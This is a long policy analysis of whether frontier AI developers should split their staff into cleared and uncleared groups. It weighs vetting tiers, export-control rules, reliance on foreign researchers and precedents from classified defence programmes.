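The top level, level 5, is for weight custodians, which suggests a small group, but the building rules imply a larger one. The protected network would support model development and training, and staff could use it only inside a "Red Zone", a hardened room without ordinary windows or wireless devices. Only people at level 5 could enter unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Taken literally, this means a researcher who used the network every day would need either level 5 or an escort all day. The SL5 Task Force's later text ties strict vetting to unescorted access to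 "Weight Enclaves", the smaller set of systems that hold the weights. If that replaced the Red Zone rule, the group would be much smaller.

RAND's later work is less prescriptive about staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with personnel security as one of its main parts. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes wider access to government personnel vetting among several forms of cooperation that would be voluntary for developers. It rates this voluntary approach low for security and government-enforced standards high, but does not equate those standards with a clearance for every researcher.

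| Proposal | Staff covered | Type of vetting | Size of the inner group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | All research staff and data-centre staff | Government clearance | Most of the research organisation |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Every position, at five levels | Company screening, perhaps with government help | Weight custodians, or far more if researchers need unescorted entry to Red Zones |
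| SL5 Task Force, later text | People with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves | Government vetting or the industry framework | Probably small |
| Mitch and colleagues, voluntary option | Staff at developers that take part | Access to government vetting | No set size |

The political case has since moved towards making security compulsory. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government must treat the security of frontier developers as its own national security responsibility rather than leave it to them as a business decision. If the government accepted that principle, a developer could no longer refuse a split merely because it was expensive, although the principle does not determine which staff would need clearances.

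### The costs its supporters accept

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow research and uses a 10% slowdown as his example. A developer that slowed down alone might lose to its competitors, so he wants every American developer to bear the same burden. He argues that the country would be better off doing research at 90% speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen.

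That comparison is between perfect security and no security. Suppose instead that the American advantage is the speed of research multiplied by the share of advances kept from rivals, and that developers already keep half of them secret. A 10% slowdown is then worth accepting if the share rises above about 56%, and a 30% slowdown if it rises above about 71%. If Aschenbrenner's figure of 10% is about right, a modest improvement in secrecy would justify the slowdown. But he chose that figure for the sake of argument rather than measuring it, and it makes no separate allowance for researchers who cannot get a clearance.

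In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements of graphite after Leo Szilard and others pressed him to keep them secret. German physicists relied on a mistaken measurement of their own, gave up on graphite and pursued heavy water, which set back their bomb project. Secrecy about one method may have mattered a great deal. Yet neither Fermi nor Szilard was a US citizen at the time, and a citizens-only rule would have kept both out of the work.

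According to Thiergart and colleagues, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because the company would have to test and sign all code first. They add that large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

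Aschenbrenner also argues that starting early would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) supports him on timing, listing slow clearances among the main barriers to bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis. But under the present rules, the government could clear researchers before a crisis only by giving each developer classified work that required clearances.

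## The case for graded vetting without a nationality bar

A clearance requirement would exclude nearly every non-citizen from a developer's most sensitive work. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued in Just Security in July 2026 that a developer can protect this work without a general ban on foreign staff. They would divide access into tiers, vet each employee according to the harm they could do with their access, and judge people by their contacts and conduct.

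Their main reason is that so many AI researchers come from abroad. They cite a CSET finding that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A US-person rule would exclude a much smaller share, because the 70% includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad. According to Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that the administration floated barring developers' foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order.

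### Technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel start from the technology control plan, which defence contractors, chipmakers and universities already use to employ foreign persons near export-controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements:

- **Management commitment.** Senior managers commit the company to the export rules and name the people responsible for following them.
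- **Physical security.** The company keeps unauthorised people from seeing or overhearing controlled work. Tennessee Tech's *Export Control Technology Control Plan Template* suggests secured laboratory spaces. Meta has gone further for its Superintelligence Lab, which occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, as Constantin relays from the Financial Times.
- **Information security.** The company limits who can open files, code and models, and records what they do.
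- **Personnel screening.** The company decides who may have access, which is where the tiers come in.
- **Training.** Employees learn what they may share and with whom.
- **Self-evaluation.** The company audits itself, for example by comparing the permissions people actually have with the approved list.

Information security needs the most adaptation. A chipmaker can track access to controlled information by logging who opens the design files that contain it, but an AI model can generate controlled information that nobody had stored. According to an earlier Just Security article, frontier models can probably produce material covered by both the ITAR and the EAR. If a foreign engineer asked an unreleased model about missile guidance, a file log would show only that the engineer used the model. The company would need a record of the question and the answer to find out whether the answer contained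 controlled data.

Khawam and Schnabel expect such logs to deter misuse, reveal violations and give the company evidence if it reports a violation to the government. The logs would contain controlled information too, so the company would have to restrict who can read them.

### The tiers

The amount of vetting depends on what an employee can do with a model. The access levels and checks below come from Khawam and Schnabel, and the job titles are only examples.

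| Access | Example role | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| No sensitive access | Accountant | Check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted people |
| Can query unreleased models or test them for weapons and cyberattack capabilities | Biologist testing whether a model could help make a pathogen | Review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Engineer who runs the weight storage | Detailed questionnaire, a decision based on adapted clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

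Khawam and Schnabel think most employees need only the lightest check. That seems optimistic for a frontier developer, where most researchers presumably use unreleased models. The middle tier could cover most of the technical staff. Khawam and Schnabel also do not assign a tier to people who know the company's training methods, which Aschenbrenner considered the most urgent thing to protect.

### Contacts instead of passports

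The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, which concerns foreign companies that have lawfully received American military technology. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (2026) allows such a company to share unclassified items with employees of other nationalities without asking the State Department each time, if it guards against diversion. It can do this by requiring employees to hold clearances from its own government, or by screening them and using non-disclosure agreements.

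The screening checks for substantive contacts with countries under US arms restrictions. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business relationships, a residence, a salary and continued allegiance. Nationality alone does not bar access. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, is presumed to pose a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

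A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude a Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto since childhood and has no remaining ties to China, but it would admit a French citizen who earns consulting fees from a company in Shenzhen. The contacts test would probably do the reverse.

A Chinese researcher who phones their parents in Chengdu every week is a harder case. The State Department's guidance covers family contacts, according to a summary by Learn Export Compliance. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls has called the test a discretionary standard. A cautious company could disqualify every researcher who makes such calls, which would come close to a nationality bar.

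Section 126.18 is also a weaker precedent than Khawam and Schnabel suggest. Its exemption applies to foreign companies and organisations, so a US developer could adopt the test, but passing it would not authorise anyone at Anthropic to see ITAR data. The section also still takes nationality into account, since it offers a route without contacts screening to employees whose nationalities are all from NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland.

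The State Department has proposed deleting the regulation's statement that nationality does not prohibit access, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department said the change would not alter its view that vetting exists to prevent diversion. The statement was still in the regulation in June 2026.

For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt SEAD 4, the government's guidelines for deciding security clearances, and focus on foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Adjudicators using SEAD 4 consider how recent and serious a problem is and whether it exposes the person to pressure. The Security Executive Agent also lets them recommend approval with an exception when specific safeguards can manage the risk. A developer could similarly approve an engineer with family in China on the condition that they handle model weights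 only alongside a colleague.

Other parts of SEAD 4 would transfer less well. A company that copied the rule on resolving doubt would reject people simply because it could not verify a life spent abroad. An executive order gives people who are refused a clearance some rights of review, but a rejected employee at a private developer would have only discrimination law and whatever appeal process the company chose to offer.

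### The government's offer to help with vetting

A week before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI. They had 120 days, until 3 October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with threat intelligence, joint security research and better protection for data centres.

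The agencies therefore had to create partnerships but did not have to include vetting in them. Trump did not specify whether the help would mean searching intelligence files for a named applicant or only advising a company's own investigators. He also did not say whether it would cover non-citizens, who matter most to Khawam and Schnabel's argument.

Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* identifies the NSA's AI Security Center as the office responsible for the partnerships. The center belongs to a part of the NSA that works with defence contractors on cyber threats, so it has useful experience of sharing intelligence with companies. But investigating job applicants is different work, which DCSA normally does.

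Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* reported in July 2026 that the White House had not set up a counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum technology. In later testimony to the same House committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith of the Hudson Institute was still asking the government to provide vetting and investigative support. Feith also wanted security to address conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, which fits the middle view well.

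According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times in November, seven weeks after the deadline, that it ran strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Those are the company's own measures. The government could be helping without either side publicizing it, but a developer cannot plan its staffing around a service whose terms nobody has published.

### California's disclosure rules

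Most frontier developers are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background checks by outside agencies. An employer that commissions a report on a candidate's character, reputation or way of life must explain the investigation in writing and get the candidate's written permission. The notice must also tell candidates that they may see the agency's file and get a copy, according to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce.

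In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that the act in effect prevents companies from doing counterintelligence assessments, because the candidate should not see the result. Lyons is a former CIA officer who advises companies on economic espionage. The concern is reasonable, since a candidate working for a foreign service could learn from the file which contacts had attracted attention.

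But the act leaves developers more room than Lyons suggests. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that the notice and permission rules do not apply when an agency investigates suspected wrongdoing. The rules cover an employer's own checks only when those checks involve certain public records, such as arrests, lawsuits and tax liens. The 2009 version of the act, in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), also let agencies withhold some of their sources. A developer could have former intelligence officers on its staff review a candidate's foreign contacts largely outside the act. The act makes it awkward to hire outside specialists for this work, which matters more to a small developer than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

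Khawam and Schnabel propose that the government keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. Giving only a recommendation would protect intelligence sources, but the developer could not judge the government's reasoning, and a candidate whom investigators had confused with someone else might never learn of the mistake.

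### Licences and the policy of denial

Vetting does not replace an export licence, and the developer must keep an employee away from the controlled work while the licence application is pending. Some EAR exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

Each application covers one person, so a developer with 40 Chinese researchers in controlled roles would have to file 40 applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for each person's education, jobs, research, publications and military service, with an explanation of any gaps. The employer must also describe precisely what the person will do with the technology and where. Approval lapses with the person's visa or work authorisation. These requirements suit an engineer on a production line better than a researcher who changes projects every few months.

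Khawam and Schnabel reply that a good control plan would require licenses for only a few roles. That is true only if control lists cover little of a developer's unpublished work, which remains uncertain. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June showed that the number of roles requiring licenses can change overnight.

The ITAR present a more basic problem, because a developer cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Since the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals, Khawam and Schnabel accept that developers may have to exclude them from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some tests for chemical or biological dangers. This would be a nationality bar, though a limited one that would not affect green-card holders.

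The nationality bar could exclude slightly fewer people. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that, besides deleting the nationality phrase, the State Department has proposed counting only a person's current citizenships and permanent residencies. An engineer who was born a Chinese citizen and is now solely Canadian would then be treated as Canadian.

Khawam and Schnabel would let Chinese nationals use internal models except in weapons-related tests, and would rely on access tiers and logs to manage the remaining risk. But a researcher could receive ITAR data by accident, perhaps after an ordinary question about radar, and the log would show the violation only afterward.

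### What a private check can find

A contacts test works only if the company can discover the contacts. Lyons told the Senate that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Companies must look for such a salary under section 126.18, but an employee sent to steal secrets would leave it off the questionnaire. Lyons wants a public register of foreign state backing that would include key employees' membership of foreign recruitment programmes.

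The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom Aschenbrenner cited, is more encouraging for private vetting. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. He had secretly built a business in China while working at Google and, according to Lyons, openly pitched the stolen designs to investors there. An investigator who read Chinese business sources might have found the company without access to intelligence files, but only by checking again after Ding was hired. Continuous vetting of people with sensitive access therefore seems more useful than a longer questionnaire at the start.

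The OpenAI recording device case illustrates a different gap. *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company* (Carter, 2026) reported that the engineer charged in the case had worked there since 2025. The alleged contact was with a Saudi royal, and Saudi Arabia is not on the ITAR's list of restricted countries. A developer that copied section 126.18 literally would not have treated the contact as a warning sign, even if the engineer had reported it. SEAD 4 has no fixed list of countries, so a review based on it could have considered the contact.

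Private checks can probably catch false identities, undeclared companies and public affiliations. They are much less likely to catch a secret payment or pressure on a relative. This is a strong argument for government help in vetting the few people who can copy the weights, but that help does not require a citizens-only clearance.

### A faster route to citizenship

OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan has proposed a faster route to citizenship, which would enlarge the pool of people the government can clear. Permanent residents ordinarily wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, or three if married to a citizen, which is too long for a developer that needs a cleared researcher next year.

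Citizenship would make these researchers eligible for a clearance, though those with parents in China would still face questions about foreign influence. For work restricted only by export rules, a faster green card would be enough.

Either change would need political support that was scarce in 2025. Kraus (2025) wrote in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that the administration had not treated foreign-born AI researchers as a priority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, largely avoided a question about the administration's philosophy on recruiting the world's best AI talent.

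## The case against dividing the staff

Opponents of splitting a developer's research staff would protect its secrets by other means. They argue that the United States needs its foreign researchers, that rivals will make the same discoveries anyway, that a small group sworn to secrecy escapes scrutiny, and that limits on copying protect secrets better than rules about people. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

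### Researchers from abroad

People who grew up abroad do much of the best AI research in the United States. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) describes the contest with China as largely zero-sum, since each Chinese-born researcher who moves to the United States is one fewer for China. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* rejects that view but warns that limiting access could weaken the United States more than China.

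The best current figures are in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). It samples more than 10,000 people who had papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in the field, and uses the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. It continues a series begun by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's last edition was *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives the figures for 2019. The 70% that Khawam and Schnabel cite comes from CSET, which counted a different group.

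| Source | People counted | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading researchers in the United States, chosen by their papers from 2010 to 2021 | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | NeurIPS 2019 authors working in the United States | First degree: 31% United States, 27% China |
| MacroPolo | NeurIPS 2022 authors working in the United States | First degree: 75% United States or China |
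| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS 2025 authors working anywhere | First degree: 57% China, 13% United States |

CSET's 70% figure is a poor guide to a developer's staff today. About three-quarters of those researchers held university posts, and most were late in their careers or retired. CSET recorded where they worked in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

In 2025, roughly two-thirds of the sampled researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree abroad, much the same as in 2019. About 34% of the sample worked in the United States. People with American first degrees made up 13% of the sample, and 89% of them stayed in the country, so they accounted for about 12 of those 34 percentage points.

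The country where someone earned their first degree is an imperfect proxy for citizenship, though. Someone who came to the US from Beijing for a doctorate in 2012 may be a US citizen by now. The proxy can also err the other way. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang grew up in China but studied at Berkeley, so he counts as American under this proxy.

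None of these figures shows how many people a US-person rule or a clearance requirement would exclude at a particular developer. Just Security notes that company-level shares are not public. There are only fragments:

- When Meta launched its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.
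- The government approved 219 people for H-1B visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, as Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*. That number leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas, and some of the 219 may have left.

Supporters of a cleared group can reply that it would exclude foreign researchers from some projects, not from the company or the country. They also worry that researchers will take what they learn back to their home countries. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found 80 researchers with a past or present US affiliation among the contributors to DeepSeek's papers. These researchers were the most cited group in the pool, and most now work in China. But a study that starts from a Chinese company's papers will find people who went to China. Sheehan and Zhuang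 started from 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States and only ten worked in China, though one of those ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose models many American startups now use.

The newest data also weaken the claim that the United States leads in researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 41% of the 2025 sample worked in China and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier the United States had led by 46% to 27%. A separate count by The Economist, summarised in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, puts 37% of top researchers in China. The United States still gains far more researchers from abroad than it loses, but putting them off is now riskier.

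### China as an alternative employer

When an American developer excludes a researcher, a rival benefits only if the researcher has somewhere better to go. Sheehan told KrASIA that work at the forefront of AI, once scarce in China, was plentiful there by 2025. KrASIA also reports that ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou have recruited Chinese graduates of American universities at NeurIPS.

Leaving a cleared workforce can be difficult. During 2026 China began to require some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement now also applied to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, stresses that this is not a blanket ban and that outsiders do not know whether all the affected researchers' families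 face the same rule. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the list of people to grow. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg concluded that ambitious researchers might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

China is therefore a real alternative for a Chinese citizen willing to settle there, but a worse one than it was in 2025 for anyone who wants to keep moving between the two countries. The restrictions fall on the most senior people, whom an American developer would least like to lose. An Indian or Canadian researcher would more likely go to another Western developer with looser rules. Even the Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic in 2025 partly over its public statements about China, went to Google, as Metz and Tan report.

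### Google DeepMind and the London problem

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a large research staff in London. A US-only rule would exclude nearly all of them, rather than a minority who hold visas. A British researcher in London is a foreign person, and the London office could not get a US facility clearance. If Lutnick's June letter had concerned a Google model, Google would have needed licences for British staff to use a system they might have helped to build.

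Google could keep the restricted work in California, but it would have to break up any team that spans the California and London offices. It could also ask for exemptions for its London staff. Or the US government could accept British security vetting, much as section 126.18 of the ITAR does. That would help the British staff but not necessarily their colleagues from India or China, and City AM notes that Britain's AI sector has long depended on people from abroad.

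The London office may be able to do without the most sensitive projects, as a supporter of a cleared group might argue, if those projects are Pentagon contracts. It is much harder to believe that the office can do without the methods for training the next model if its own researchers are inventing them.

### Whether rivals will get there anyway

Soghoian objected to the NSA's plan on the grounds that foreign companies would simply do the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. According to Geo News, the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs in the 1990s but ultimately failed.

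This objection is strong for mathematics, where a rival needs only capable people, computing power and time. It probably holds for many training methods too, since Chinese developers have repeatedly released models soon after comparable American ones. It is weak for model weights, because a rival has to pay for chips and electricity to train a model of similar ability, while a thief gets the finished model without that expense.

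Intelligence officials have an argument for keeping even mathematical work secret. VandeHei reports that they feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Preventing theft would delay a rival by the difference between the time it needs to discover something and the time it needs to steal it. Suppose a Chinese team would find a weakness six months after an American one, but could steal the finding after one month. Secrecy would then give banks and browser makers five more months to replace the vulnerable encryption.

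Delay matters more when the lead is short. Some estimates put Chinese developers 90 days behind. If that is right, a two-month halt would use up two-thirds of the lead, provided those developers kept working. This is a stronger argument against a pause than against a split, but clearing a team also takes time, and the team would lack any researchers who could not get clearance.

The futility argument also weakens the talent argument, because it matters less where the best researchers work if rivals soon discover everything for themselves. An opponent who makes both arguments must hold that discoveries are hard enough for talent to matter but easy enough for secrecy to fail. These could both be true, since a delay of a few months could be worth a great deal to a company and very little to a government planning for decades.

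### Who checks the people inside

When only cleared staff may discuss a piece of work, fewer colleagues can catch their mistakes, and the public may not learn that mistakes were made.

The encryption findings of late 2026 are an early example. On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, and that there was no immediate, widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, then issued one statement that named no algorithms, and that academic cryptographers were mostly silent. Those who knew the details were, as Soghoian understood it, "sworn to secrecy" and would lose access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. Outside experts had no good way to check the official reassurance. By contrast,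 any competent reader could look for errors in the other cryptographic research Anthropic had published on 30 November.

VandeHei likened the NSA's private dealings with the developers to a secret regulatory regime. A developer's own employees are one of the few checks on such arrangements. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). People familiar with OpenAI told Reuters about years of ignored security warnings. If the details of those lapses had been classified, telling a reporter could have been a crime.

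Supporters can answer that the cleared group need not consist only of people who want the project to succeed. OpenAI promised the Pentagon that cleared safety and alignment researchers would stay involved, and cleared employees can take complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. Security researchers also commonly withhold details of a flaw until it is fixed, so nobody in this dispute is asking developers to publish everything immediately. These are fair points, but the government would still choose the reviewers. A developer's best safety researcher could be excluded from the review for being a German citizen.

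The objection also applies to a company's own secrecy, such as OpenAI's project tents, which keep colleagues from checking one another's work. A clearance makes this worse by adding criminal penalties and taking away the company's power to decide whom to admit.

### Limits on copying, and separate sites

Many opponents would restrict what anyone can copy, cleared or not. A cap on outgoing data, like Anthropic's, is the clearest example. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and a company lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the system that holds them. Copying the weights out would take 200 days, during which the company has a good chance of noticing.

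The risk of hacking is a good reason to start with such controls. Metz and Tan report that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. A rule about employees' nationality would not have stopped the hacker, who was not an employee, but keeping sensitive designs out of the general messaging system might have limited the damage.

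But a cap leaves training methods exposed. Logging what people ask internal models, as Just Security recommends, would reveal some misuse but miss information shared in private conversation. Whoever administers the controls can also switch them off, so even a developer that relied mainly on technical limits would want to vet its administrators thoroughly, and would end up with a small inner group of vetted staff.

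The other substitute is to set up a separate laboratory where everyone holds a clearance and leave the developer's main research organisation alone. Everyone in a team would have the same access, and people would know the conditions before they applied. This would still divide the workforce by site, because only vetted staff could do the work at the laboratory.

A separate cleared site would need its own computers and copies of any models and methods its staff used from the main company. It would protect only work that began there or moved there permanently. If the main laboratory invented a method and the cleared site adopted it, hundreds of uncleared people would still know it. A separate site is therefore much better suited to government work than to the secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect.

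### The facts in dispute

Supporters of a cleared group, supporters of graded vetting and opponents of any split differ partly over how much risk to accept. They also disagree on five questions that evidence could help to answer:

- **Can the work be separated?** A cleared group needs a boundary that sensitive methods seldom cross. Graded vetting needs only different levels of access to shared systems. Opponents expect ideas, code and people to cross any boundary constantly.
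- **How long does vetting take?** A researcher who waits a year for a clearance may be too late for the project. Company checks should be faster, though export licences can still cause delays.
- **Who is shut out?** The answer depends on how many staff are citizens, permanent residents or visa holders, which developers do not publish, and on how adjudicators treat family abroad.
- **Does research suffer?** Opponents expect a larger loss than Aschenbrenner's illustrative 10%, from missing researchers and from colleagues who cannot talk to each other.
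- **Do people leave?** Excluded staff may resign, and so may colleagues who qualify but dislike the rules. The cost to the United States depends on whether they go to another American company, to London or to Beijing.

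## Can sensitive work be walled off? Classified divisions at defence contractors

American aircraft makers have built secret and ordinary aircraft inside the same company since the Second World War, so a company clearly can separate sensitive work from the rest. It is less clear how much the separation burdens its managers, and whether an AI developer's work would divide as easily.

### How a contractor keeps classified work apart

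A contractor usually puts a classified programme in its own building, or in a locked part of one, with a separate computer network that has no open connection to the company's ordinary one. Engineers can bring unclassified files in fairly easily, but someone has to check that a file contains nothing classified before it goes out.

A special access programme has a company security officer who keeps its access list. OpenAI advertised for one. Programmes also have cover names that reveal nothing about the work. While the F-117 stealth aircraft was secret, for example, its programme was called Senior Trend. If a programme's existence is secret, its staff cannot tell colleagues what they work on.

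Engineers charge their hours to a separate account for each contract. Only accountants and government auditors with access can see what the money was spent on, while everyone else sees totals. Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, includes the results of classified programmes in the figures for each business segment. The company says these programmes are under the same internal controls as its other work.

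A company can formally exclude an uncleared executive from classified matters and still give them unclassified facts about a programme, sometimes including its budget or staffing. A finance director might therefore know that a project needs 200 more engineers but not why.

Keeping people out can also weaken security. *Need for DOD Inspections of Special Access Contracts*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a plant where control of classified documents had deteriorated. The Pentagon's own security representative there had too much other work and little experience of information security. GAO thought regular visits from the Defense Investigative Service, a forerunner of DCSA, might have prevented the problem.

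### Skunk Works

Lockheed's Skunk Works is the best-known classified division. The engineer Kelly Johnson set it up in 1943 to build the XP-80, an early jet fighter. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, Johnson's team designed and built the aircraft in 143 days, a week less than the government had allowed. The formal contract arrived four months after work began. The division, officially called Advanced Development Programs, later built the U-2 spy plane and the F-117. Lockheed Martin's *Missions Impossible* places it in Palmdale, California. It belongs to the company's Aeronautics segment, which also makes the F-35 fighter.

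Johnson wrote 14 rules for running the division, which an aviation forum reproduces as *Kelly Johnson's Skunk Work Rules*. Under these rules, the manager should have almost complete control of the programme and report to a division president or someone higher. The team should be 10% to 25% the size of a normal project's. Johnson wanted few reports, but he required a monthly cost review that included a forecast to the end of the programme.

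These rules probably explain more of the speed than secrecy does. Secrecy helped by keeping visitors and committees away, but a company can give a small team a powerful manager and little paperwork without clearing anyone. The Good Science Project's essay on how the division worked treats it as a great research laboratory inside the kind of large bureaucracy that usually builds slowly. A developer that copied only the division's secrecy would not gain the advantages of its rules.

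Nor could a developer easily copy the handshake deals, since it cannot request clearances without a classified contract.

### Boeing

Lockheed sells mainly to governments, so much of its staff already works under security or export rules. Boeing is more like an AI developer because it also has a very large commercial business selling airliners worldwide. It does much of its secret aircraft work around St. Louis, home of the military business it acquired in its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Its counterpart to Skunk Works is Phantom Works.

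In March 2025 the Air Force chose Boeing over Lockheed to build its next fighter, the F-47. Lockheed Martin (2025) recorded a $66 million charge, mostly for equipment and other assets it no longer needed after losing. Boeing can keep the F-47 away from its airliner engineers near Seattle because they can improve a 737 without knowing how a fighter evades radar.

Some of Boeing's military aircraft share a design with its airliners. The P-8, which hunts submarines, is a modified 737. Boeing assembles the airframe at Renton, near Seattle, where it also builds 737 airliners, and then installs the sensitive military electronics at another site. Nothing secret has to go back into the airliner. SpaceX makes a similar distinction between its commercial Starlink satellites and Starshield, its government business.

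The arrangement works less well when the whole aircraft is sensitive. For the new presidential aircraft, Boeing started with two 747s it had built for an airline, but it had trouble finding enough mechanics who could get the necessary clearances.

### Contractors with foreign owners

A foreign-owned company can do classified work in the United States if its American subsidiary keeps classified information from its parent. The US government uses two main arrangements for this.

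Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps seats on the subsidiary's board. Its representatives can discuss ordinary business, but outside directors, who are cleared US citizens with no previous ties to either company, must outnumber them. These directors and the subsidiary's cleared officers form a committee that oversees classified and export-controlled work. The subsidiary must also control visits and communications with its parent. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms maker, operates under such an agreement. Before a subsidiary can access the most sensitive material, including Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the government may have to decide that giving it access serves the national interest.

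A proxy agreement goes further. The parent hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens, who run the subsidiary almost as an independent company. The parent still receives the profits but has a say only in a few fundamental decisions, such as a merger, a sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing. In return, the subsidiary can compete for work at any classification level.

In both cases the parent pays for work it cannot inspect. If the subsidiary loses money on a secret project, the parent may learn how much was lost but not what went wrong.

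An AI developer whose foreign investors held small stakes and no board seats would need much lighter measures. These agreements would not help Google DeepMind's London office, because they protect an American business from a foreign owner, and Google DeepMind's owner is American.

### The A-12 and what its managers could not see

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy's carriers, and a special access programme from the start. In January 1988 the navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop it and build eight test aircraft. The ceiling price was $4.777 billion, and the companies had to pay any costs above that. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives the main dates:

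- **July 1989.** A navy cost analyst noted that the contract could exceed its ceiling by about $200 million.
- **October 1989.** The Pentagon comptroller's office projected an overrun of $500 million and a year's delay. It withdrew the draft after the navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed.
- **March 1990.** Gary Christle, a senior Pentagon cost analyst, gained access to the programme's cost reports on 26 March. Within two days he estimated an overrun of at least $1 billion.
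- **26 April 1990.** Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the programme would continue and mentioned no obstacle to completing it under the existing contract.
- **31 May 1990.** The navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion.
- **1 June 1990.** The companies told the navy that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.
- **7 January 1991.** The navy terminated the contract.

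By December 1990 the navy's programme office expected the companies' costs to reach $7.5 billion, 57% above the ceiling. The government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991), and the companies had not delivered any aircraft.

#### What secrecy caused

Secrecy kept the A-12's cost reports from the people whose job was to find overruns. Christle's office normally reviewed the costs of large contracts, but Abba (2026) writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that it could not review the A-12's. The navy was already sending the companies' monthly cost reports to the Defense Secretary's staff every quarter, but the staff stored them under special access rules. If Christle had seen them in July 1989, when the navy's analyst noticed the problem, he might have raised the alarm eight months earlier.

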